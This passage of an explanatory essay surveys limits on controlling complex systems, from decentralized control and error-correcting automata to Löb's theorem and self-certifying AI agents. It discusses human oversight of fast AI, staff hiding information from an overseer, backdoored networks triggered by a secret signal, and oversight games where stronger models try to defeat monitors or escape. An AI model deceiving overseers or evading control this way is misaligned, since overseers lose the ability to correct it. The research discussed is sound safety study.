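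*Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) gives another reason not to rely on the counts. Gene regulatory networks, which the earlier method ranked among the hardest to control, become particularly easy to control if the changing quantities belong to the connections instead of the parts. All these results also use a much higher standard of control than regulation usually needs.

### Several controllers

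The limits so far apply to a single controller that can use all the available readings. In a large system, several controllers often act on different information. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that having just two such controllers can greatly change the control problem.

In one version of Witsenhausen's problem, a quantity starts at random around zero, with a typical size of 5. The first controller measures it exactly and can shift it, for a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the shift. The second measures the result with noise of typical size 1 and has to cancel it. Its action carries no penalty, but the square of whatever remains is added to the total. For a single controller in a problem like this, the best rule is linear, with a response proportional to the estimated deviation. With two controllers, the best linear rules give an average total penalty of about 0.96. If the first controller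 instead shifts the quantity to the nearest multiple of 7, the second can safely take a reading of 13.4 to mean 14, and the average penalty falls to about 0.19.

The first controller's action now also serves as a message. Combining acting with signalling is so hard that nobody has proved which rule is best. Engineers can't generally expect the best combined result from designing each controller separately.

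Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, that planning for several agents who share a goal but each see only part of the situation is, in general, also hard for computers. The planner has to decide in advance what each agent will do after any sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, an agent has 1,023 possible histories to plan for in ten steps. With two or more agents, any general method of finding the best plan takes time that grows, in the worst cases, faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption, as most claims of this sort do.

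*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief. A single controller can summarise everything it has seen as one set of probabilities. Two agents with different observations have different probabilities, and each has to allow for what the other might believe. If they share all their observations, the problem becomes one of central control again, but sharing only some of them may not help in the worst case. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that allowing communication left the worst-case difficulty unchanged for every class of problem they studied. They also found useful classes that a computer can solve quickly, such as some in which the agents pursue a definite goal and neither agent's actions affect the other's state or observations.

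For Ellen's machinery, this means adding controllers does not simply add their capacities. But the hardness results apply to finding the best plan. Adequate plans may be much easier to find, especially when designers keep the controllers' areas separate.

### Overseers slower than the system

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, applies limits of speed and bandwidth to human oversight of AI. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that meaningful human control of a superintelligent AI is essentially unattainable on the current path. For Aguirre, such control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.

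His main illustration is a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass at the company. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy "quite persuasive" and says that well-meaning staff would find ways around an executive who is almost never available, until the company ran without her.

Whether the executive can correct an error depends on how much it grows during one response, as with the stick on the fingertip, and not only on the ratio of 50. Suppose a harmful trend in the company doubles every month, and she takes eight of her own hours to notice it and respond. The trend grows by 47% in the meantime, which she can probably correct. If it doubles every day, it grows about 100,000-fold. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* suggests that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people,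 which is a reason to expect fast growth. But fast thinking does not make every harm grow fast, because physical processes such as building a factory or poisoning an aquifer take time.

Bandwidth is a weaker obstacle than it first appears. In theory, controlling a trend that doubles every company month takes one bit for every 14.4 hours of the executive's time. Controlling a thousand separate trends would take a thousand bits over the same period, about as much information as 300 digits, which she could read in a few minutes. The five requirements also differ in how much communication they need. An order to shut down takes one bit, and a fixed limit on behaviour may need no messages at all, just as the tray collects its marbles without observing them. Understanding the system and overriding individual decisions take far more communication.

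However, the data-rate theorem assumes that the sensor detects the deviation and encodes it using a scheme shared with the controller. The executive depends on reports the company writes. If her staff leave out a trend because they think it's unimportant or want to hide it, a faster channel only brings her more of the wrong information. Aguirre's separate argument, that control sets people against a more capable opponent, is therefore stronger than the argument from speed, and also strengthens it.

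Slow people already control fast machines by setting goals for other machines. The landlord, for example, does not approve each time the boiler switches on or off. Aguirre accepts that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, using formally verified systems whose abilities grow gradually. But he thinks this would require companies to reverse almost completely how they work now. His claim is about practice, while Landry and Ellen claim that control is impossible. Aguirre's claim would be wrong if people could build fast overseers that deserved their trust.

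Aguirre also imagines a newly made AI that is loyal to its creator, a potted fern, and can ask the fern one question a week. One yes-or-no answer a week could in theory keep up with an error that doubled every eight days. But the AI chooses the question, so the fern cannot raise a problem the AI has overlooked.

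## Whether unreliable correctors can correct one another

Anything that corrects errors can also make them, so it seems to need a corrector of its own. This regress of correctors would apply to a fast overseer for an AI system. Ellen raises the same problem for his self-sufficient machinery. He writes that before it could rely on inspections of its own code, it would need an error checker that stayed perfectly accurate for thousands of years, a checker for that checker, and so on.

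The regress can end with a corrector that nobody checks. A caretaker might test the office thermostat against a glass thermometer and assume the thermometer is accurate. The computer scientist Péter Gács noted in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (1989) that research on serial computers, which carry out one step at a time, has to assume that some part of the machine is immune to faults.

Giving every checker its own checker would require an endless series, which nobody can build, but a short series may be enough. If each checker misses one error in ten, and the misses are independent, six in a row miss only one in a million. But checkers can also add mistakes. If the last one spoils 1% of the good results it receives, about 1% of the final results will be wrong, no matter how many checkers came before it.

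The remaining possibility is that the correctors all check one another, which can work even if each is unreliable. For example, suppose three memory cells store the same bit. At every step, each cell replaces its contents with the majority of all three, and each independently writes the wrong bit 1% of the time. The majority changes only if at least two cells err in the same step, which happens about once in 3,400 steps, compared with once in 100 for a single cell that keeps copying itself. With seven cells, the majority changes about once in 2.9 million steps. With enough cells, the memory can last for any chosen finite time, even though no cell is especially reliable.

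### Von Neumann's voters

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build whole machines this way in lectures he gave in 1952 and published as *Probabilistic Logics* (1956). He assumed that every component errs with the same probability e, independently of everything else. A component that stores a bit by repeatedly passing it back to itself gradually loses it. After s rounds, it still holds the right bit with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ˢ. If e is 1%, that probability is 57% after 100 rounds, close to the 50% expected from chance.

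Now take three lines that should all carry the same message, each wrong with probability p, and feed them into a component that outputs the majority. At least two of the lines are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter errs. The new error is therefore

e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

Further votes, each on three independent copies of the previous result, give the following error rates.

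| | Voters err 1% of the time | Voters err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one vote | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| After two votes | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| After three votes | 1.1% | 30.9% |
| In the long run | 1.03% | 50% |

When the voters' own error rate, e, is small, the error settles just above it, at about e + 3e², but the message disappears if e is more than 1/6. When nearly half the lines are wrong, a vote multiplies the surplus of right lines over wrong ones by 1.5, while the voters' own mistakes multiply it by 1 − 2e. The product is below 1 when e is more than 1/6, so each vote shrinks the surplus.

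Voting strengthens whatever most of the lines already carry, which may be an error. If 60% of the lines start out wrong, good voters raise that share to 64.5% at the first vote and eventually to about 99%.

In most of a machine, the inputs to a component carry different messages, so a designer can't take a vote among them. Von Neumann's first general construction makes three copies of everything at each stage. It works only if components err less than 0.73% of the time, and a calculation ten steps deep needs about 59,000 times as many components. He called this impractical. The final output also still comes from a single component, so it can't be more reliable than that component.

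He removed that limit by sending each message along a bundle of lines. A bundle might count as "on" if at least 80% of its lines are on, as "off" if at most 20% are, and as a malfunction otherwise. If 100 lines each err 1% of the time, independently, the chance that 20 or more are wrong is less than one in 10¹⁹. Some parts of the machine compute with the bundles, and others restore them by taking votes among their lines. The machine has to shuffle the lines before each vote, because otherwise three copies of the same line could end up in one vote, where they would all be right or all be wrong.

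Whatever the bundle controls must also have many parts. A muscle with thousands of fibres meets this requirement, but a valve with a single motor would again make the result depend on one final component. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings, because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

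### Gács's cells

Unlike von Neumann's circuits, a cellular automaton needs no connections between distant lines and no designer to decide what each part does. It is a row or grid of identical cells that repeatedly update their states. Every cell follows the same fixed rule, which depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. For decades, mathematicians wondered whether such an array could store even one bit if every cell sometimes erred.

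Local voting fails in a row of cells. Suppose every cell should hold a 0 and noise produces a run of ten 1s. Cells inside the run agree with their neighbours. At its ends, local votes don't reveal which side is wrong, so the ends wander at random. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, explains that the run will eventually disappear, but the average wait is infinite, and many other runs appear in the meantime.

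Toom, a Russian mathematician, solved the problem for a flat grid. In his best-known rule, each cell takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The north-eastern corner cell of a square patch of wrong cells has correct neighbours to its north and east, so it becomes correct, which exposes the cells next to it to the same correction. If no new errors occur, a patch ten cells wide vanishes in 19 steps.

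Many expected reliable correction to be impossible in a single row of cells, until Gács (1986) found a rule that works. He gave a fuller account in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2001). The cells form groups called colonies, and each colony behaves like one cell of a larger and more reliable automaton. In one illustration, a colony has 31 cells of 12 bits each. Every cell uses five bits for its address within the colony, and one bit can hold a piece of the colony's shared record. Twelve of these pieces make up the state of one larger cell. The larger cells also form colonies, and so on without end.

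An error in a larger cell requires at least two separate errors close together in the colony beneath it, so its probability is proportional to the square of the smaller cells' error rate, ε. Suppose this probability is 1,000,000 × ε², because such a pair could occur at many places and times. If ε is 10⁻⁸, the error rates at the next three levels are 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻²². If ε is 10⁻⁵, the second level errs ten times as often as the first, and the hierarchy is useless. The smallest cells, like von Neumann's voters, must therefore be reliable enough before correction can help.

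Gács's design combines an endless series with a circle, because each level corrects the level beneath it and is made entirely of that level. In *A reliable Turing machine* (2021), Gács and Ilir Çapuni extend the method to a machine that works one step at a time, and they stress that all the higher levels exist only in simulation. When a large burst of errors damages several colonies, the lowest level repairs only their layout and leaves higher levels to restore the lost information. According to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), one of the main difficulties is that a long series of errors can produce something that resembles a valid colony. Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami report in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) that Gács's automaton is so large and complicated that very few people have managed to simulate it.

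The theorem assumes that, for some sufficiently small ε, the chance that any given k cells all err in the same step is at most εᵏ, whatever happened before. Within that limit, an adversary could choose the errors, so they don't have to be fully independent, but large simultaneous failures must be very rare. Errors must also be temporary, meaning they change a cell's state but not the rule it follows.

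The row must also be infinite, because every finite noisy array eventually loses the information it stores. In the known designs that keep information when infinite, though, the time before a finite version loses it seems to grow exponentially with size. Georgii Kurdyumov showed in 1980 that no program can decide for every noisy automaton whether it loses its information. *Undecidable quantum storage* (Douglas and Mghirbi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint prepared with AI help, claims something similar for certain quantum memories. As with other programs, a designer can still choose an automaton that has been proved to work, and Gács's has been.

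### One liar among four

A faulty part can also send different messages to different neighbours. For example, a worn sensor may produce a voltage that one computer reads as "on" and another as "off". Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) describe such faults as treachery among generals of the Byzantine army. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell one another what they heard. All the loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

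If one of three generals may be a traitor, they cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants will act together and that they will obey a loyal commander. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the second tells him that the commander said "retreat". The second lieutenant may be lying, in which case the first must attack, or the commander may have given them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who heard "retreat" from the commander must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do different things by giving them different orders.

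Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is lying, each loyal one has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is lying, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

The three introduced the problem in an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, which shows that a group generally needs 3n + 1 members to tolerate n liars. If the members sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, 2n + 1 are enough. Both results guarantee only agreement, so if a lying commander sends all his lieutenants the same bad order, they will all obey it.

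### Circles in organisms and organisations

Cyberneticians and biologists have also described living things and organisations as circles of parts that sustain one another, but their accounts cover error much less. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen began publishing on metabolism-repair systems in 1958. In these systems, metabolism turns food into products, and repair uses some of the products to rebuild the metabolism as it wears out. Something must then rebuild the repair process, which starts a new regress.

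Rosen's solution was mathematical. Let f be the metabolism, b one of its products, and Φ the repair process that makes f from b. If no other repair process available to the system would make the same f from b, then f and b together determine Φ, and nothing outside the system has to specify it. Rosen proved that this circular arrangement is consistent under that demanding condition. He also claimed that no computer could fully simulate such a system, but Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a computable version in 2009. The basic model includes no noise, so it shows how a system can make all its own parts but doesn't show that the system would detect a badly made one.

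Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and leading cybernetician, argued in the 1970s that an observer belongs to the system he describes, and that what he takes to be a stable object is something that stays the same as he repeatedly acts and observes. Arithmetic gives a simple example of this stability. If we halve a number, add one, and repeat with the result, we approach 2 from any starting point. From 4, we get 3, 2.5 and 2.25. The same mathematics explains how people who keep adjusting to one another can settle on a shared view. But the rule determines where the numbers settle, regardless of the starting number, so the fact that people settle on a view is not evidence that it is accurate. Von Foerster's wider claims about knowledge are philosophical and do not follow from the arithmetic.

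The management theorist Stafford Beer applied cybernetics to organisations in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). His viable system model has five functions: the operating units, coordination between them, day-to-day control, a function that looks outward and ahead, and one that sets policy. Each operating unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale. In Beer's scheme, the whole organisation is also an operating unit of something larger, which can correct it, so the policy function is not a trusted last corrector.

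Beer also drew on McCulloch's idea of "redundancy of potential command". In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch uses this term for a part of the brain in which command passes from point to point from one moment to the next. In an office, the caretaker might take charge when a pipe bursts and the accountant when the bill arrives. Many good organisations work roughly this way, and Beer's model is a useful checklist for finding what an organisation lacks, but it isn't a theorem. A company can have all five functions and still go bankrupt, and the model gives no error rate below which the functions can correct one another.

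### Errors that happen together

Von Neumann's result is much stronger than these accounts, but it depends on errors being independent. Suppose several copies of a program each fail 1% of the time, and a perfect voter takes the majority. In the last column of the table, a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause that affects all the copies at once.

| Copies | Majority wrong, independent failures | Majority wrong, a tenth of failures shared |
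|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

Shared causes make failure about four times as likely with three copies and about 3,000 times as likely with seven, and no number of copies can bring the probability of failure below 0.1%. If all the failures were shared, voting would increase the number of wrong answers. Three copies that always fail together 1% of the time, followed by a voter that errs 1% of the time, give the wrong answer in almost 2% of cases.

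Engineers have tried to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write different programs for the same task. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, each working alone, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

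Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 cases of joint failure. The programmers had tended to go wrong on the same difficult inputs, even when they had made different mistakes.

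Supporters of the technique, notably Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the students had not followed the strict procedures it requires. The experiment also covered only one task. Most of the programs' failures still occurred one at a time, so combining separately written programs may still help. But the experiment shows that having separate authors is not enough to justify multiplying the programs' failure rates, as people had often done. Several copies of one AI model checking one another would be worse, because they would share nearly all their blind spots.

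Whether errors coincide can matter more than how many there are. Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025) demonstrate this in *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*, where they give each cell of Gács's automaton a counter that forces an error whenever it returns to zero. If neighbouring counters are out of step, the forced errors are scattered and the automaton repairs them. But noise occasionally produces a signal that travels along the row and synchronises the counters it passes. Whole stretches of cells then fail together, and no information can cross them.

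When noise is very rare, these synchronised stretches last a long time, and the automaton loses its stored information. At a certain higher noise level, the automaton keeps its stored information because the noise repeatedly puts the counters out of step. A maintenance team that resets every backup on the same morning synchronises them in a similar way.

### What an error-correcting code protects

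Critics of Ellen and Landry often respond to the claim that small changes must accumulate until machinery escapes control by saying that machines can use error-correcting codes. One suggested that an AI could give its successor codes so good that its copies would almost never become corrupted before the end of the universe. Another pointed out that machines can compare stored copies, which makes mutation far rarer in software than in living things.

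Unreliable correctors can correct one another when the task is storing data. Suppose a machine keeps seven copies of a trillion-bit program. Each stored bit flips with probability one in a million per day, and every night the machine restores each bit to the majority value of its seven copies. If the flips are independent and the voting is reliable, an error gets through about once in 80 million years. Von Neumann showed that the voters could be unreliable too, if the machine had enough of them. Ellen's demand for a perfectly accurate checker is therefore too strong, at least for this task.

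An error-correcting code can only restore a message that somebody has already chosen. If every bit is written three times, the valid words are 000 and 111, so a decoder corrects 010 to 000, even if 0 was the wrong message to send. Similarly, a thermostat may keep its setting of 20 °C indefinitely and still leave most of an office too cold because someone has moved its sensor next to a radiator.

Ellen makes this point by going through the layers of a computer system. Redundant copies deal with flipped bits, checksums with garbled network traffic, and virus scanners with known malicious programs. Each new layer brings new kinds of error, and success at one layer is little evidence of success at the next. For example, an attacker who tampers with a neural network's training can make it misbehave only when it receives a secret signal, and a code that protects the network's stored numbers will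 preserve that behavior too.

Learning makes the problem harder. When a program changes because it has learned something, a code that compares it with the original removes the change as damage. If the machine instead copies the change into all seven stores, the code preserves it, whether it is good or bad. Something else has to decide which changes to keep. Gács's theorem also stops applying to Ellen's machinery when it learns or gets new hardware, because the theorem requires every cell to follow the same rule forever. Gács expected many of his techniques to work for permanent faults too, but a permanent fault is still a departure from a known rule.

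The critic who compared software with living things accepted that codes do not cover every change from learning. He argued that they could still preserve a program that evaluates later changes, which would be a trusted last corrector made of unreliable parts. Ellen replied that machinery cannot both adapt to new conditions and keep checking itself against an original. This reply is too quick, because only the evaluator has to stay the same, like the fixed switch on the self-rewriting heating program.

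Landry compared the preserved instructions to one person trying to command 100,000 others, all shouting in a huge auditorium. The comparison would be fair if the evaluator had to persuade the other parts. It is less convincing if those parts cannot run new code or obtain power without the evaluator's approval, although someone would have to make sure they never found a way round it.

A better objection is that the evaluator has to judge new changes by old standards. It could reject everything it cannot assess, as a conservative checker does, but the machinery might then learn very little. If it accepts more, it may approve a process that releases a poison unknown when its standards were written, and every copy of the evaluator would make the same mistake. Ellen also expects that some group would eventually launch machinery without an evaluator, which would spread faster without that restraint.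 Codes could not prevent this, so the other machines would again have to police the machinery that lacks an evaluator.

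## Whether a system can certify itself or its successor

Voting among copies cannot remove a mistake in the standard that they all apply. Suppose an evaluator approves changes to a factory's software only if they keep the solvent in the groundwater below a set limit, and its designers entered the limit in the wrong units. Every copy of the evaluator would apply the same wrong limit, so catching the mistake requires checking the standard itself. A mathematical proof would be the most convincing check, but a proof is only as reliable as its axioms, and checking those starts the regress again in another form.

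### What a formal system cannot prove about itself

Gödel's second theorem concerns a very modest assurance, that a formal system never derives a contradiction. Let T be a consistent system with enough arithmetic and with axioms that a computer can recognise, and let Con(T) be the arithmetical statement that T is consistent. Then

T ⊬ Con(T)

where ⊬ means "does not prove". A proof of Con(T) within T would have been worth little anyway, since an inconsistent system would prove its own consistency too. Other systems can prove Con(T). Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic in 1936, but he used a principle that arithmetic itself cannot prove, and anyone who doubts that principle needs a further proof.

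Martin Löb published a more general theorem in 1955. Write □P for the statement that T proves P, and ⊢ for "proves". Then

if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only when T already proves P. Gödel's second theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". The formula then means that T never proves 0 = 1, that is, that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove 0 = 1.

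Löb's proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P". If T proved S, it would also prove that S is provable, and so it would prove P. T can carry out this argument, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable". Now suppose T also proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"). Then T proves "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. So T proves S, and therefore P.

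### Why each successor has to be weaker

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines what this means for an AI that builds its own replacement. A tiling agent approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent runs the factory and acts only when it can prove in T that an action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, because it would have to do all the successor's thinking first. It therefore has to prove a general statement, that every action the successor takes will be safe. All it knows about a future action is that the successor will have proved it safe in T. To conclude that the action really is safe, the agent needs

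□(the action is safe) → (the action is safe)

for every possible action. But if T proved this for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove every action safe, including opening the solvent valve. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Undecidability stops a checker from judging every possible program, whereas this obstacle arises with a single successor whose program the agent fully understands.

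An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be some basic system, and let T₁ be T₀ with an added axiom that whatever T₀ proves about safety is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because the axiom lets it accept T₀'s safety proofs. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 successors, but the last one uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀.

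Each successor lacks only one assurance about proofs that its predecessor had. T₉₉, for example, can contain the same chemistry and engineering as T₁₀₀. Designers who accept T₀ have little reason to stop at 100 levels. With a million levels, a program that replaced itself every week could continue for about 19,000 years, though one that replaced itself every second would run out of levels in under 12 days. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly resolved the puzzle. They left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

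When Yudkowsky announced the paper, he said he wanted proofs because testing leaves a separate chance of disaster at every rewrite, and these chances build up over many rewrites. With proofs, the risk does not build up in this way because they all depend on the same axioms, though if an axiom is false, many of the proofs may be worthless at once. He limited the argument to changes inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable, and described the paper as very far from how a realistic AI would work. A reader objected that there are so many possible AI designs that work on any one of them will probably turn out to be irrelevant. The objection looks stronger now that the leading systems are neural networks, which do not choose their actions by proving theorems.

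### Trusting aims and probabilities

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have played as well as it did. But *Vingean reflection*, on Arbital, explains that they had good reason to believe it was searching effectively for winning moves, because they knew how its search worked. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on making this kind of reasoning reliable for an agent whose later versions may be far more intelligent than it is.

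An agent that relies on its successor's aims usually has to give up certainty. To prove that the successor will always serve those aims, it would again need a general statement about actions it cannot list, and Löb's theorem would apply as before. Deep Blue's programmers had written an exact definition of winning into the program, and a lost game did no harm. By contrast, developers who train a large neural network cannot read its aims from its code, and a failure may do serious harm.

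An agent can also settle for a high probability that its successor's conclusions are true. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning of this kind. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this fact to sketch theorems about agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. The paper studies updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It needs to know the rule its later version will use to choose, but it does not need to know what that version will choose.

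The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that results depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks, since otherwise an agent could do worse simply because it stayed the same. Another rules out failures of coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the chance that it presses red the other time is above two-thirds, it should press red this time too, although it would earn more by pressing green both times. The theorem has to exclude such cases because the agent could gain by modifying itself. A third assumption is that each modification changes only one later choice.

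Demski and colleagues also assume that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what that choice would be. They consider this assumption rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience: Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for errors in this estimate. An error of a given size can make modification look better by at most that amount, and the average error of an agent that learns in a suitable way falls to zero. But the average can fall to zero even if large errors continue at ever longer intervals, say at the 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and any of them could lead the agent to open the valve. The follow-up can drop some of its other assumptions if the agent has to explore its surroundings, but it would be unsafe for the agent to learn what the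 valve does by opening it.

Under these theorems, an agent preserves bad aims as well as good ones. An agent whose aims include the solvent limit in the wrong units would have no more reason to modify itself than an agent with the right limit.

### Belief in one's own future beliefs

Mathematicians often believe a conjecture is probably true before anyone has proved it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an ideal reasoner that does the same. It gives a mathematical statement a probability and revises it as it has more time to think. The probability works like the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any trader who follows an efficient program to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

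On the assumption that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, the reasoner gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%, even if it now considers the statement unlikely. This resembles the □P → P that Löb's theorem rules out, but with confident belief in place of proof and high probability in place of truth.

The reasoner still has to deal with sentences that behave like the defiant lamp, such as "the reasoner's future probability for this sentence will be below 50%". Assuming the future probability is exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so the reasoner considers it very unlikely. Assuming only that the future probability is extremely close to 50%, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of about 50%, because it can't tell whether the true figure is slightly above or slightly below. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a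 shorter account of the same theory, therefore states the result for a reasoner that can access its future beliefs only with limited precision.

The result guarantees good behaviour only in the long run and does not specify when it begins. Demski and colleagues note that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, a serious weakness if its first important decision comes early. The theorem also covers beliefs about statements, not the safety of actions. Demski and colleagues found that logical induction does not yet support a suitable version of their decision theory, so nobody has combined the two results into an agent that can justifiably trust its own future choices.

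### A checker outside the system

Engineers can avoid the problem of self-certification by leaving the checking to a small program that people trust for other reasons. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes software that can rewrite the rules by which it runs, but only if such a program accepts a proof that the change meets a stated policy. A person or a language model can propose any change, but must supply the proof.

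In Amin's main example, the policy is that a change must preserve everything that already works. The expression (2 3 4) has a number where the name of an operation would normally be. The gate lets a programmer make that number mean "multiply by 2", so that the expression gives 24, because existing calculations are unaffected and 1 + 2 still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The policy can also change, but only through another gate one level up.

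Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because the proof checker never has to prove its own reliability. But this requires people to be right about the checker and the policy. If the factory's software used the wrong solvent limit from the beginning, correcting it would change existing results, so a policy like Amin's would block the correction. Someone would have to notice the mistake and change the policy through the gate described above.

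*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a gate to approve or reject an AI agent's changes to itself. The gate limits the total chance of error instead of requiring certainty. The agent can modify a small add-on to a language model and the software around it, but the model itself stays frozen. A simple way to stay within such a limit would be to allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly approving the first change, half that for the second, and so on. The total chance of ever approving a bad change would then stay below 5%, however many changes there are.

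This needn't take many tests. Suppose a bad change is one that makes the agent fail more than 1% of the time. To approve the first change, the gate would need about 370 tests in a row without a failure. By the 20th change, the permitted chance of approving a bad change would be about one in 21 million, but about 1,700 tests without a failure would be enough. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and count the right things as failures. The gate also can't give the agent abilities that the frozen model lacks, because it only selects among behaviours the model already produces.

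### Overseers in stages

If no system can certify an equal, perhaps a trusted system can check one slightly stronger than itself, which can then check the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely such a chain is to hold. They treat each stage as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat oversight, and they measure skill with Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use:

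chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the stronger system's rating in the game minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance of winning, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%. As a system's general ability increases, its rating in a particular game stays flat until it is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when more ability no longer helps.

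Suppose the last system in the chain is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. The next table compares a game that gives overseers a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal ability with a game that gives them none. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

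| Stages | Ability gap at each stage | Chance at each stage, with the advantage | Chance that all succeed, with the advantage | Chance that all succeed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, adding stages helps up to four because it makes each gap smaller. Beyond four, the extra chances to fail outweigh that benefit. Without the advantage, a single stage is best. Engels and colleagues show that when a game strongly favours overseers and ratings rise in this way, the best number of stages approaches one for every 174 points of ability. The best number for a gap of 1,500 points would then be nine.

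They fitted the model to games played by 14 language models and measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The success rates below are for a gap of 400 points and the best number of stages.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate | Best number of stages as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% | Rises |
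| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% | Rises to two, then returns to one |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Rises |

A judge guessing at random would be right in half the debates, so even the best of these figures is barely above chance. Engels and colleagues contrast such rates with the American standard for nuclear reactors, which limits the risk of core damage to one in 10,000 per year. They also note that the risk accumulates if the whole process has to succeed repeatedly.

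There are several reasons not to apply these percentages to real oversight. The models' ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap assume that the fitted lines stay straight beyond the data. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to play a part, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might behave quite differently. The faults in the code had to pass only automated tests and were often obvious to people. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

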